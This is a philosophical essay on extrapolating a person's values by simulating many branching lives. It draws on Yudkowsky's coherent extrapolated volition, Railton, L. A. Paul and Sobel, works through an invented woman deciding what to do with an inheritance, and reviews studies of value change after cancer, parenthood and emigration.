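# Branching in simulated lives: extrapolating a person's values when each run ends differently

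## Why one simulated life is not enough

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the person they wish to be. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a powerful AI should act on whatever the extrapolated volitions of all humanity agree on. He called this shared part coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Philosophers had long asked, without AI in mind, what an individual would want if they saw their situation clearly.

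One way to extrapolate a person's values would be to simulate them living through things they have not yet experienced, such as having a child, falling seriously ill or moving to another country, and see what they care about afterwards. But the same person can start such a life twice and end up caring about different things.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky argues that a friend who knows this and gives Fred box A has done what he asked but has not helped him. Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box and will wish he had chosen B, a choice he would not have regretted. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and "box A" was only his guess about which one that was. Had he known, he would have asked for B. Yudkowsky calls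 A Fred's decision and B his volition.

To extrapolate Fred's volition here, we only need to correct one belief, leave the rest of him unchanged, and ask him again. He will want box B whether he learns the truth from his friend or by lifting the lid himself, today or next week. He would also accept the correction at once if someone explained it. Yudkowsky uses *distance* to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the present person, so the distance between Fred and his wish for box B is very short.

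Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer from a fictional group of islands where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and asks him the harder question of what the code of an AI that is good for humanity should look like. To answer it, Fred would have to learn whole disciplines, acquire new skills, answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps become smarter. Even a perfect crash course would take years. Yudkowsky remarks that different "Everett branches" of Fred would not write identical code and would probably write different AIs. (On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, history splits into parallel branches whenever a quantum event can go more than one way.) Yudkowsky also wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of these later Freds, who have given up so much of what the islanders believe.

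Some things about Fred remain predictable. He doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but Yudkowsky is confident that Fred would not want anyone to build a machine that covers the solar system in paperclips. But nobody can check which of the later Freds got the rest of the design right.

### Idealized selves

Both of Fred's cases fit idealizing subjectivism, the view in metaethics that a thing is valuable for you if, and because, an idealized version of you would value it. This idealized version is a hypothetical person, usually you with more information, more time to think and fewer confusions.

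For an idealizing subjectivist, your idealized self's attitudes make a thing valuable, so if two equally idealized versions of you disagree, there is no further fact to check them against. Someone who believes that value exists independently of anybody's attitudes might also consult an idealized self, as a reliable guide to what is valuable. If two such guides disagreed, at least one of them would be wrong, even if nobody could tell which.

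Peter Railton developed a close relative of the view in *Moral Realism* (1986). He imagines giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full information about his body, psychology, history and circumstances. Railton calls this idealized person A+ and asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's place. He asks what A+ wants for A rather than for himself because the two have different needs. A+, for instance, has no use for more information. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse, and that clear fluids would soon make him better, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton disagrees with idealizing subjectivism on one point. He holds that the facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make the fluids good for him, and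 that Lonnie-Plus's wish follows from those facts.

Lonnie's case is still quite like Fred's boxes. A doctor could tell him everything he needs to know in a minute.

### Experiences that facts cannot replace

There are things a person cannot learn from a doctor or anyone else. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) builds her argument on a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary is a neuroscientist who has lived since birth in a room without colour. She knows all the science of colour vision, but when she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul calls such an experience *epistemically transformative* because it teaches a person something they could not have known beforehand. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes a person's sense of who they are, for instance by changing their basic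 preferences. Here, a transformative experience means one that is both.

Paul's main example, in this paper and in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, is having a first child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Transformative Experience* describes the personal side of this change, in which a parent's core preferences and life goals often shift to center on the child.

Paul criticizes the way people ordinarily decide whether to have a child, which is to imagine what parenthood would be like and compare it with life without children. Decision theory requires a value and a probability for each possible outcome. You multiply the two, add up the products for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Paul objects that a prospective parent can't assign these values. Rules designed for people who don't know the probabilities don't help either. Under *maximin*,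 for example, you choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but you need values to know which outcome is worst. Statistics about other parents don't supply the missing values because, Paul argues, researchers don't yet know which traits determine whether a given person would gain from parenthood.

If she is right, supplying facts is the wrong way to idealize someone who faces this kind of choice, yet many descriptions of extrapolation amount to doing that. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* lists three directions in which to extrapolate a person: more knowledge of facts and expected outcomes, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. None of these requires living through anything new. Yudkowsky's earlier essay, from 2004, went further. The ideal he wanted to approximate included giving someone new knowledge, having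 them think for a year, and seeing what their opinion would be "after growing up for fifty years", which means simulating a life.

Paul briefly considers a similar case, in which a perfect physical duplicate of you has the child first and then reports back. She doubts that the report would teach you what parenthood is like, any more than a duplicate could teach Mary what red is like. But if the duplicate told you what values to assign to your own version of the experience, she allows that you could go back to using decision theory. She sets this aside as science fiction with no bearing on a real couple's decision, which seems fair. It is the relevant case for extrapolated volition, though, because someone acting on your behalf needs to know what your duplicate came to care about and can know this without feeling what the duplicate felt.

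Some philosophers think Paul exaggerates the problem. *Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to her, argues that new experiences resemble familiar ones, and that this partial knowledge is often enough to estimate rationally how desirable a new one would be. *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting* (2015) argues that what an experience is like depends entirely on accessible facts about the person and the experience's other features. If both are right, a woman without children could make a decent guess at how much she would enjoy motherhood. She would still have to work out what she would care about once her preferences had changed, which is harder to guess by reflection alone. The claim about accessible facts helps the case for simulation, because a simulator has only facts about the person and the world to work from. It can succeed only if those facts determine what the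 person would go through, or at least how likely each outcome is.

### Ana, and what a run is

Ana, an invented example, is 30, healthy and childless, and lives where she was born. She has received an inheritance and must decide whether to keep it for children she may have, give it away, or spend it on a different life for herself. She suspects that her view would change if she became a mother, fell seriously ill, or emigrated, and she would like to know how.

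A *run* is one simulated life, from a fixed starting person to a stopping point. All of Ana's runs start from Ana as she is now. A *branch* is one course a life can take from the same starting person, and each run follows one branch. The *resulting values* of a run are what the simulated person cares about, and how much, when the run stops. Following Railton's precaution, the question for an older, simulated Ana is what she would want the 30-year-old to do with the money. What she would do with it herself may depend on needs that the 30-year-old doesn't have.

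Everything that follows assumes that the simulation is accurate, and sets aside whether the simulated people would themselves matter morally.

Even an accurate simulator can produce different lives on different runs. Yudkowsky says no amount of computing power could predict a person perfectly, because quantum events can go either way, and he describes the output of extrapolation as a range of possibilities for which there may be no single definite answer. Each accurate run is therefore a life Ana could have had, and an accurate simulator produces each kind of life with roughly its real probability. Yudkowsky calls the unpredictability that comes from several outcomes being probable *spread*, and he distinguishes it from *muddle*, which is self-contradiction in what someone wants.

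### How runs of the same person come apart

Chance events can make one run of a person's simulated life differ from another. "Life is chaotic, small things have large effects", Yudkowsky writes, in a passage on how a bird chirping outside a programmer's window might alter the future of humanity. If Ana conceives a month later in one run than in another, she has a different child. Suppose one child is healthy and sleeps well, while the other needs surgery in the first week and years of treatment afterwards. Both Anas love their child, but the mother of the healthy child wants the inheritance to go on a bigger house near a good school, and the other wants it to go to the hospital.

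Two runs can also diverge when the same external events happen in both. Suppose Ana gets the same diagnosis on the same day in two runs, has the same treatment and makes the same recovery. In one, she stops caring about her career and wants to spend her time and money on her friends. In the other, she becomes guarded and wants above all never to depend on anyone again. The difference comes from Ana herself, including how she had slept, what she remembered while the doctor was talking, and whom she happened to phone first. An exact copy of her would presumably respond in the same way, unless the brain's workings involve chance. Illness gives runs many opportunities to diverge like this. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that transformative experiences can be positive, negative or mixed, and that many build up gradually over a long time. A change that builds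 up over three years could take a different course at any point in that period.

The order of events can matter even when the events are the same. In two runs, Ana might emigrate and have a child, but in a different order. If she emigrates first, she spends some years abroad as a single woman, makes friends there, and raises a child who belongs to the new country from the start. If she has the child first, she learns to be a mother with her own mother nearby, and loses that when she emigrates. The first Ana might well end up caring more about her independence, and the second more about keeping a family together. Philosophers call such a result path-dependent.

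Nobody can say directly what a person with full information would want, but we often have a good idea of how someone's desires would change if they learned one more thing. Railton therefore suggests, in a footnote, that we might reach A+, the fully informed person, through a series of small changes in belief. He adds that this works only if the order of the changes makes no difference in the end, which he calls "a big 'if'". Railton was writing about beliefs, and the assumption looks much less plausible for births and emigrations, which change the person who meets the next event.

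### What a single run can show

Suppose someone simulates one life for Ana, and the older Ana at the end is certain the money should go to the hospital. Her certainty is poor evidence about the other branches, because the Ana who wants the bigger house may be just as certain. A single run shows that the 30-year-old could come to hold these values, but not whether she nearly always would or would only after an unlucky birth, because one run could end this way in either case.

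Looking for regret doesn't help much either, although it worked for Fred. It singled out box B because he would have regretted box A and been satisfied with B. Paul mentions that having a child may change a parent's preferences, so that she rates well an outcome she would have rated badly beforehand. Ana may then be glad she had children in one run and glad she didn't in another. If she has no regrets in either run, the test can't choose between them.

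A woman of 60 would have had other values if she had married someone else, but her values still count for her because she lived the life that produced them. Ana is 30, and none of the simulated lives has happened to her. Acting on the first one would let an accident that never happened to her decide what happens to her money, when a different accident would have led to a different decision. So it isn't too much to ask for several simulated lives, even though real people live only one.

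Yudkowsky's proposal was less vulnerable to this because he wanted to extrapolate humanity as a whole, not one person like Ana. He thought some wishes of a planet's population might be much more predictable than those of any one person, just as an insurer can forecast next year's number of house fires without knowing whose house will burn. To find out whether a result comes from Ana or from the accidents of a particular run, we have to restart her simulated life from the same point and see where it goes.

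## Choosing which experiences to simulate, and in what order

Before anyone restarts Ana's life, they have to decide whether to choose what happens in it. They could start from the 30-year-old and let events take their course, so that each kind of life turns up about as often as it would in reality. But Ana wanted to know how motherhood, serious illness and emigration would change her view. If she is unlikely ever to emigrate, few runs will include it, and she will learn almost nothing about its effect.

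The other option is to make sure that the event happens. We could keep only the runs in which Ana chooses to emigrate, or we could intervene and have her employer transfer her abroad at 35. If she chooses to emigrate, something earlier made her want to leave, perhaps a quarrel with her family, and that quarrel will also affect what she cares about at 60. The transfer happens in every run, whatever Ana was feeling at the time, so it shows more clearly how moving abroad changes her. But she may take to life abroad less well if her employer sends her than if she chooses to go. A list of experiences should therefore specify how each one comes about.

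### The size of the choice

Suppose the list has ten items, each of which happens at most once in a life. Each item either happens or doesn't, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, subsets, counting the one in which nothing on the list happens. If all ten happen, they can come in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1, or 3,628,800, orders. Counting every order of every subset gives 9,864,101 sequences. This count leaves out timing and detail. Ana could have a child at 31 or at 41, and her serious illness could be a cancer that surgeons cure in a month or a disease she has for the rest of her life. Each sequence would also need more than one run.

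Some combinations are impossible. Ana can't become a widow before she marries, and she can't have a child and also stay childless all her life. One incompatible pair rules out a quarter of the subsets, leaving 768, and no single life can contain everything on the list. A fast enough computer could work through ten million sequences, but no Ana would know from experience both what it is like to raise a child and what it is like to reach 80 without having had one, unless she lived more than one life.

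### One advisor who has lived every life

The best judge of two lives would seem to be someone who has lived both. Full-information theories of a person's good rely on something like this idea. As Norlin (1995) summarizes them, they hold that a person's good is more or less whatever she would choose for herself if she fully grasped, in thought and imagination, her circumstances and the lives open to her. Railton's A+ belongs to this family. Connie Rosati calls such views ideal advisor theories, because the informed self advises the actual one.

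Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that this approach is unworkable. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, explains his objections. Two of them assume that some lives can't be evaluated without experiencing them, which is close to what Paul says about parenthood, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

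The second claim rules out the simplest arrangement, in which Ana's advisor lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, because remembering one life would distort her experience of the next. Suppose she raises a child to adulthood and then goes back to being 30 for a life without children. She will spend that life missing her child, so she will learn what childlessness is like for a bereaved mother, which is not what Ana wanted to know. If the childless life comes first, she comes to motherhood after fifty years of pleasing herself.

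The version that Sobel considers most plausible uses amnesia. The advisor lives one life, forgets it, lives the next as if it were her first, and recovers all her memories at the end. The amnesia keeps earlier lives from affecting how she experiences later ones, but she still has to judge them all afterwards, and Sobel argues that remembering a life can be very different from living it. Suppose that in one life Ana joins a convent at 32 and finds peace in prayer. The advisor remembers that peace, but she also remembers thirty lives in which she had no religious faith, and the prayers no longer move her. Her outlook now differs so much from the one she had in the convent that she may be unable to say how good that life was.

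Sobel also worries that the whole process might drive the advisor insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to Ana to speak for her would go insane.

Sobel's other two objections would arise even without amnesia. One is that an advisor's outlook keeps changing, so her advice at one time may conflict with her advice at another, and it seems arbitrary to favour one moment. For Ana's runs, the choice of stopping point therefore matters as well as the choice of events. At 45, with a teenager in the house, she may want the 30-year-old Ana to save all she can for school fees, but at 75 she may wish she had travelled.

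The last objection is that an advisor who has known a nearly perfect existence might conclude that her ordinary counterpart would be better off dead. She would judge ordinary life by how far it falls short of what she had known, as we might judge our own lives after an accident that caused severe mental damage. Less extreme lists can produce the same distortion. If Ana has ten years of great wealth in a run and then loses it, she may see the 30-year-old's comfortable flat as a hardship, though she would have been delighted with it after ten years of poverty.

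### Several advisors with one life each

Muehlhauser and crazy88 reply with a model inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. We simulate several versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and appoint some of them to a parliament whose members vote and trade. No member lives more than one life, so none needs amnesia. Incompatible experiences go to different members, so one Ana raises the child and another grows old without one. Ana's runs work the same way, except that they all start when she is 30. Muehlhauser and crazy88 think this model avoids three of Sobel's objections, but that the one about being better off dead plausibly still applies.

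They admit that no member of the model's parliament has had all the experiences she would need to compare her life with every other, so each may overvalue or undervalue some part of her own life. They say this might be fatal to a theory that defines what is good for a person, since such a theory has to be right in every case. It need not be fatal to extrapolation, which they understand as a method for finding out what a person values with reasonable accuracy. This seems right, but an idealizing subjectivist can't rely on it so easily, because on that view there is no further fact about the person's values for the parliament's verdict to match.

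They also note that someone has to decide which versions of the person sit in the parliament. If most of the lives a person could live would drive them insane, choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad". The parliament avoids the problem of Sobel's advisor, who had to hold too many lives in one mind, but we still have to choose which of the ten million sequences to represent.

Rosati raises a different difficulty, which using several advisors does not solve. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu, 1997) describes her as arguing that the judgments of our fully informed selves lack authority for us. Rosati argues that because full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, they can't deal properly with the question of what kind of person to be. Someone's ideals may conflict with her motives, as when Ana is stingy but wishes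 she weren't. Beaulieu replies by treating personal ideals as part of a person's motivation, so Ana's wish to be generous enters the extrapolation alongside her stinginess. Yudkowsky's version does much the same by including our wish to be better people.

If Beaulieu is right, an advisor can take Ana's ideals into account, but it remains unclear how much the advisor should experience. Full information appeals to us for two reasons. We think that what is good for a person must have some connection with what moves her, and that better-informed motives are improvements on ignorant ones. As the list of experiences gets longer, these two thoughts start to conflict. An Ana who has lived through all nine compatible items knows much more than the 30-year-old whose money it is, but may have very little in common with her.

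### When the order decides the result

Order can still matter after every simulated Ana has been through everything on a compatible list, because an early experience can change how a person takes the later ones. When that happens, the resulting difference between the Anas is permanent.

Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or errors of logic. Ana is generous with her friends and would be dismayed to learn that it would convert her too. If she reads it at 31, she goes through her illness as an egoist, and when friends sit by her hospital bed, she concludes that useful friends are worth having. If she falls ill first, then by the time she reads the novel she has spent a year depending on people who gained nothing from helping her, and it may strike her as clever but false. Both Anas have read the novel and been ill, but they want different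 things done with the inheritance.

The two Anas would disagree about whether the novel should be on the list at all. The converted Ana thinks it showed her a better way to live, while the 30-year-old thinks it would brainwash her. For an idealizing subjectivist, the answer depends on which Ana counts as idealized, which is the question we started with.

A machine that produces bliss raises the same problem. People who spend time in it come to think of that time as the highest good, because the pleasure is so strong. It affects them the same way as good food, travel or love, only more powerfully. Ana currently values many things above pleasure, but after a month in the machine she wants the whole inheritance spent on more hours in it. We could call this an addiction, or we could say that she now knows how good the experience is and the rest of us don't.

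Excluding every influence that would have worked whatever its content is a poor rule. It would exclude a speaker who can persuade Ana of anything, and the fact that such a speaker persuaded her of egoism does count for little. But it would also exclude parental love and homesickness, because a mother would have come to love whichever child she had, and most people grow attached to whatever town they grew up in. And it would allow the novel, which works because of what is in it.

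Order matters more for the novel than for the machine. The novel may convert Ana at 31 but not at 50. A strong enough machine will convert her whenever she enters it, so whoever puts it on the list has already decided the result.

### Five ways to draw up a list

The most natural list contains *the experiences Ana will probably have*, which we get by letting her simulated life take its course. It works best for someone whose future is fairly settled, because the older selves we consult then resemble the person who will have to live with the decision. But Ana's future depends on what she does with the money. She is more likely to have children if she keeps it for them, and more likely to emigrate if she spends it on a different life, so she has no single probable future until she decides. The rule's main fault is that it carries a person's bad luck into her extrapolated values. If a girl's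 family will never let her go to school, her simulated selves will probably have no education either, and they may well end up content with her confinement.

*Wide coverage of human lives* corrects for this. We could give Ana the experiences of rich and poor people, soldiers, nuns, farmers and prisoners, even if she is unlikely ever to have them herself. The case for wide coverage is strongest when a decision affects a great many people, or when the decider's whole society may be wrong. Yudkowsky wanted extrapolation to go far enough to find out which of our ordinary practices we would later regard with horror, as we now regard slavery. A slave owner's probable experiences would not have included being a slave. The main problem is that "wide" has no neutral meaning. Sampling from everyone alive today gives a different list of lives from sampling everyone who has ever lived, and choosing lives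 for variety gives rare ones far more weight than either. Wide coverage also includes torture and heroin addiction, and it isn't obvious that Ana would understand her own values better after experiencing those.

We could use *the experiences Ana asks for*. She has already named three. This respects her authority over her own life, and it fits Yudkowsky's requirement that a volition take into account only the desires and parts of a personality that the person would want it to. It works best when people know roughly what they are missing, and often they don't. Fred, on his islands, couldn't have asked to study computer science. Someone who despises foreigners is unlikely to ask for ten years of living among them, although he may need that more than anything he would ask for. The rule also leaves no room to criticize Ana's list, yet if she discovered that it would make her stop caring about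 her friends, she could reasonably conclude that something was wrong with it.

*The experiences that bear on the decision* are a much shorter list. Parenthood bears on whether Ana should keep the inheritance for children, being poor on whether she should give it away, and emigrating on whether she should spend it on a new life. Three experiences have only 16 possible sequences, counting every order of every subset. This rule works best when the options are few and clear, as they are here. Its main fault is that we need values to decide what is relevant. Whether illness bears on the inheritance depends on how much security matters, and if we leave out poverty because Ana isn't poor, we have partly decided against giving the money away. An experience can also turn out to be relevant when we didn't expect it to be. If we define a relevant experience as one that changes the answer, we have to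 simulate it to find out whether it is relevant.

Any of these lists can be shortened by removing *the experiences that change Ana's values by means she rejects*. The case for doing this is strongest for manipulation. If Ana doesn't want hypnosis or brain surgery to decide what she cares about, there is no reason to let them. Yudkowsky gives some support to such filters. In one of his examples, Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. Yudkowsky would follow the later Fred, whose hatred has faded and who is horrified by the idea. Yudkowsky also suggests that an extrapolation of humanity might not follow some cultural influences, and need not search for the most appealing trash-talk television show.

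The fault in this filter is that people often object to a means because of where it leads. Ana happily reads other persuasive novels, and may reject the egoist one only because she doesn't want to become an egoist. If she can veto every experience that would change her in a way she now dislikes, her extrapolated values will be her present values with a few facts added. To avoid this, she would have to say which means she rejects without knowing where each one leads, which is hard even in familiar cases. For example, interrogators use broken sleep to wear people down, but new parents also go through months of it.

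For a decision like Ana's, it is probably best to start with the experiences that bear on it, because the fault in that rule is the easiest to correct. Anyone who thinks the list omits something relevant can propose it, and new runs will show whether it makes a difference. Ana can add her own requests too, and she can name the means she rejects before she hears any results. Wide coverage makes more sense for a decision on behalf of millions of people, where the personal history of whoever is deciding should count for less.

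### Why a wiser Ana can't choose the list

We can't avoid these problems by asking an idealized Ana to list the experiences to simulate. She would know which ones teach and which distort, but we can create her only by putting the present Ana through some experiences, and we would need the list to know which ones to use.

A questioner suggested to Yudkowsky that the best volition might belong to a rare person who was wiser than the rest. Yudkowsky asks in reply where the procedure could get a definition of "wiser" except from the judgment of the people it starts with. He says you can't ask what definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier, because nobody has told you what the word means. With wisdom, you can start by asking what definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, then ask the wiser person who results for a better one. Each round takes you further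 from who you are now, and the first has to start in what he calls "the foothills of your current self".

We could build Ana's list one experience at a time. The 30-year-old chooses the first, the Ana who has had it chooses the second, and so on. This isn't circular, because a version of Ana we already have makes each choice. But it is as path-dependent as any other method. If the 30-year-old picks emigration, an emigrant chooses the second experience, and a different first choice could have led to a quite different list.

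Requiring the Ana at the end to approve of the process that made her doesn't help much. The egoist is grateful for the novel, and the Ana who wants more hours in the machine is glad that someone put her in it. A competent brainwasher would make sure that his victims endorsed brainwashing. Since so many processes pass this test and lead to such different values, passing it is little evidence of what the 30-year-old ought to care about.

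Adding supervisors doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose ten copies of Ana spend a thousand years checking each experience before it goes on the list. We could still ask why there aren't a hundred copies, or whether another panel should check their reasoning. In practice, the present Ana, or someone acting for her, has to adopt a list that no wiser version of her has approved, or use several such lists and see what their results have in common.

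### How the chooser can steer the result

Suppose a charity that hopes to receive Ana's inheritance offers to run the simulations. It could simulate each life accurately and still choose and order the experiences so that most of the Anas might well want to give the money away. It could put several years of poverty near the end of each run, so that the memory is fresh when the run stops. It could include parenthood in only a few runs, which would give mothers' values little weight in the combined result. It could stop every run at 40, before Ana starts to worry about her old age.

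Counting the options gives an upper limit on this kind of influence. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit of information, so choosing one of 1,024 subsets carries 10 bits, and choosing one of the 9,864,101 sequences carries about 23. The real influence is smaller, because many lists would lead to the same answer. But a chooser who can keep trying lists has a good chance of finding one that gives the answer they want.

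Yudkowsky discusses a similar danger for people who build an AI to extrapolate humanity's volition. In his view, if their first attempt fails, they have demanded too little of themselves and should rethink their whole strategy before trying again. He would allow them something like three tries in all, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). He thinks they should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen, which would be four bits. He calls it gerrymandering if they search through several acceptable solutions for one that suits them especially well.

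He does allow a limited search for a procedure under which people's extrapolated wishes agree. The search must look only for agreement, cover a small number of options, and accept a procedure that is good enough. The procedure must not force agreement where there is none, and a person he calls the Last Judge must check that the answer makes sense. In his example, the search varies how far to extrapolate and tries two orders in which the procedure could work through its own questions. If neither order works, the search should stop and report failure.

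Yudkowsky was writing about procedures for extrapolating a whole species. Extending his limits to lists of experiences for one person goes beyond what he says, but the same reasoning applies, because each new list gives the charity another chance to get the answer it wants. The limits should apply to picking a list, not to comparing lists. If the charity runs a hundred lists and publishes every result, Ana learns a lot about how much the list matters, but if it publishes only the result it likes, it has used up to 6.6 bits of influence, and Ana may never find out.

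Arbital adds a reason to distrust repeated tries even when everyone is honest. If a project needed a dozen attempts to define coherent extrapolated volition, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden. The same page discusses the temptation to overrule a result after seeing it. Ancient Greeks who had built such a system might reject its output because it included no glorious deaths in battle. But if they refused to look, they could not catch a disastrous error. As a compromise, Arbital suggests letting one person see the output, with the power only to approve it or stop the process, and without passing on anything else.

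Ana could do something similar by fixing the list, the order and the stopping ages before the first run, and asking people with opposite interests, such as the charity and a sister who wants the money to stay in the family, to agree to them. Arbital points out that people who expect different answers can agree on a method more easily before anyone knows the answer.

### Two checks on a list

The choice of experiences may determine the result even if everyone accepted the list in advance. Ana can check for this by repeating the runs with one experience left out each time, which takes ten extra sets of runs for a list of ten. If the resulting values stay much the same without emigration, including it hardly matters. If they change completely without the bliss machine, the result depends on the machine, and Ana has to decide whether she accepts it as a source of values.

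A large change doesn't show that we should remove an item. We would expect Ana to care less about a house near a good school in runs where she never has a child. A small change can mislead too, because two items may have the same effect. Suppose that falling ill and nursing a dying parent both make Ana care more about security. If we drop only one at a time, the other still has that effect, and we might wrongly conclude that neither matters. To detect this, we would have to drop items in pairs, and ten items make 45 pairs.

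The other check is to run the list backwards, which takes one extra set of runs, whereas trying every order would take millions. If Ana's values come out much the same both ways, that is some evidence that the order isn't deciding the result. The evidence is only partial, because reversal doesn't move everything. If the order is a child, then an illness, then emigration, the illness stays in the middle. Some events, such as marriage and widowhood, can't swap places. Reversal also changes how old Ana is when events happen. If she has her child at 32 in one order and 44 in the other, a difference in her values may come from her age rather than the order, so the events should be close together in time where possible. Runs with the same order also differ from each other, so only a difference larger than is usual between them counts as an order effect.

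Ana needs both checks. The bliss machine could easily pass the second, since it dominates her values wherever it comes in the order, but she would notice its effect as soon as she left it out. With the egoist novel, the order could matter a great deal, and she might miss this if she only dropped items from a list that ended with the novel. If the two orders give different results, she should keep both results, because picking one after seeing them would give whoever picks it another bit of influence over what she is supposed to want.

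## How much values differ after parenthood, illness and emigration

Nobody can look up how much Ana's runs would differ, because no real person has lived the same years twice. The closest evidence comes from research on people who each had a child, fell ill or moved abroad once. Researchers usually report how much these people's values changed on average, but the variation around that average matters more to Ana. She could learn most of what she wants to know from one simulated motherhood if every new mother changed in the same way. But if half of them came to care more about their careers and half came to care less, the average change could be zero even though every mother had changed.

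### Cancer patients

Greszta and Siemińska (2011), in *Patient-Perceived Changes in the System of Values After Cancer Diagnosis*, studied 50 patients in three Polish hospitals, one to six months after a first diagnosis of cancer. Each patient ranked two lists of 18 values, one of aims in life, such as pleasure or family security, and one of personal qualities, such as ambition or honesty. They ranked both lists first by their current values, then by the values they remembered holding before the diagnosis.

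The average rank of 27 of the 36 values changed by a statistically significant amount. "An exciting life" fell from an average rank of 6.9 to 13.7, and ambition fell from 8.8 to 15.1. Family security rose from 10.0 to 5.4, and forgiveness from 12.1 to 6.9. Greszta and Siemińska suggest that patients come to prefer goals they can still pursue while ill.

They don't report how much the changes varied from one patient to the next, but we can estimate this from their significance tests. The test they used computes a number, t, as follows:

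t = average change ÷ (standard deviation of the individual changes ÷ √number of patients)

Freedom slipped by only 0.9 of a place on average, which wasn't significant, but many patients must have raised or lowered it by several places in the list of 18. The p-value of 0.296 corresponds to a t of about 1.06 with 50 patients, so the standard deviation of the changes, which measures how far they typically were from the average, must be about six places. The same calculation gives about six places for mature love and between five and six for true friendship.

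Some of this change is noise, because people who rank 18 values twice rarely produce the same order, even if nothing has happened to them in between. In earlier tests of the Polish questionnaire, the reliability of a single aim averaged 0.66, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. That much inconsistency would by itself produce changes with a standard deviation of nearly four places. The patients gave both rankings in one session, which may have made them more consistent, so it is hard to say how much of the six places is noise.

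A bigger problem is that the study measured how much patients think they have changed, because nobody questioned them before they fell ill. Someone who believes that cancer has made her more serious may remember having been more frivolous than she was. There was also no control group of healthy people, and 22 of the patients the researchers approached refused to take part, some because they didn't remember the time before the illness.

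Other studies of cancer don't agree on the direction of change. In *Quality of Life of Cancer Patients Treated with Chemotherapy*, 90% of patients named family among the things that had been important to them before the illness, but only 57% named it as important during the illness. The share naming health rose from 72% to 87%. These patients could leave family out when they named their values, whereas patients who rank a list have to place it somewhere. Still, it would be hard to predict from these two studies whether Ana would care more about her family if she became ill.

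Of the chemotherapy patients with partners, 28% said they got on better with them, 23% said they got on worse, and 49% noticed no change. Such changes could easily affect whom Ana wants to help with her inheritance, although a relationship isn't itself a value. The average would hide changes in both directions.

In interviews for *Life gives you a lemon, you make lemonade* (2025), young men who had survived cancer said they cared less about careers and possessions and more about time with family and close friends. Interviews like these help show what the changes are like, but not how many survivors changed in some other way.

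### New parents

Lönnqvist and colleagues reported in *Value change in men and women entering parenthood* (2018) that new mothers' priorities shifted towards conservation. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, conservation covers security, tradition and conformity. A simulated Ana who becomes a mother might therefore come to prefer a safe use of the money.

Long-running UK surveys also show that women's attitudes to gender roles became more traditional on average when they had children, while men's didn't. But parents of either sex who held progressive views before the birth became substantially more traditional, while those who already held conservative views didn't change significantly.

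People who give an unusually progressive answer once tend to give a less extreme one the next time, so some of the shift could be a statistical artefact. But the same effect would have made conservative parents' answers more progressive, and the surveys show no significant change in that direction. If the pattern is real, much of the variation between new parents comes from the values they started with. An accurate simulator would start every run from Ana's own values, so this variation would not make her runs differ from one another.

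*Attitudes to work and parenthood* surveyed the same young adults in Sweden three times. Moving in with a partner or having a child changed their attitudes to parenthood and to work in opposite directions. Ana might see similar trade-offs in her runs, where caring more about one thing means caring less about another. But a person can change her view of work without changing what she ultimately cares about, and only the second kind of change would decide what happens to the inheritance.

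### Emigrants

Emigrants often differ from the people who stay behind, even before they leave. *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* distinguishes two reasons why someone's values might suit a new life. She may have chosen that life because her values already fitted it (self-selection), or her values may have changed to fit it afterward (socialization). The paper finds clearer socialization when more of a person's life changes, as in migration, but describes values as largely stable.

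If Ana already has the values of a typical emigrant, moving may change her very little. If her employer transfers her abroad, her values didn't lead her to move, so studies of people who chose to move may underestimate how much she would change.

Migrants are also hard to keep track of. In *The mixed blessings of migration*, Lönnqvist, Leikas and colleagues followed Ingrian Finns, people of Finnish descent who moved from Russia to Finland between 2008 and 2013. They had data from 225 people before the move, 155 half a year after it, 133 after two years and 85 after three. They measured life satisfaction and self-esteem, not values, but a study of values could easily lose as many people. If the migrants who changed most, or who were unhappiest, go home or stop answering, the rest will look more alike than the whole group did.

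### How much change stability allows

Even if values are largely stable, Ana's runs could still differ a lot, depending on what "stable" means. The average importance a group gives to security can stay the same for ten years while half its members come to care more about it and half less. Psychologists therefore also check whether people keep their positions relative to one another, for example, whether those who cared most about security at 30 still care most at 40. They measure this with a correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same relative position and 0 if earlier positions don't help predict later ones.

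Even when early and later scores on a value are highly correlated, people who start with the same score can end up with quite different ones. Suppose the correlation over ten years is r, and we pick out people who cared equally about security at the start. If the relationship is roughly linear, the standard deviation of their later scores is √(1 − r²) times that of the whole group. With a correlation of 0.8, which most people would call stable, that is 60% of the whole group's standard deviation. With 0.6 it is 80%, and with 0.9 it is still 44%.

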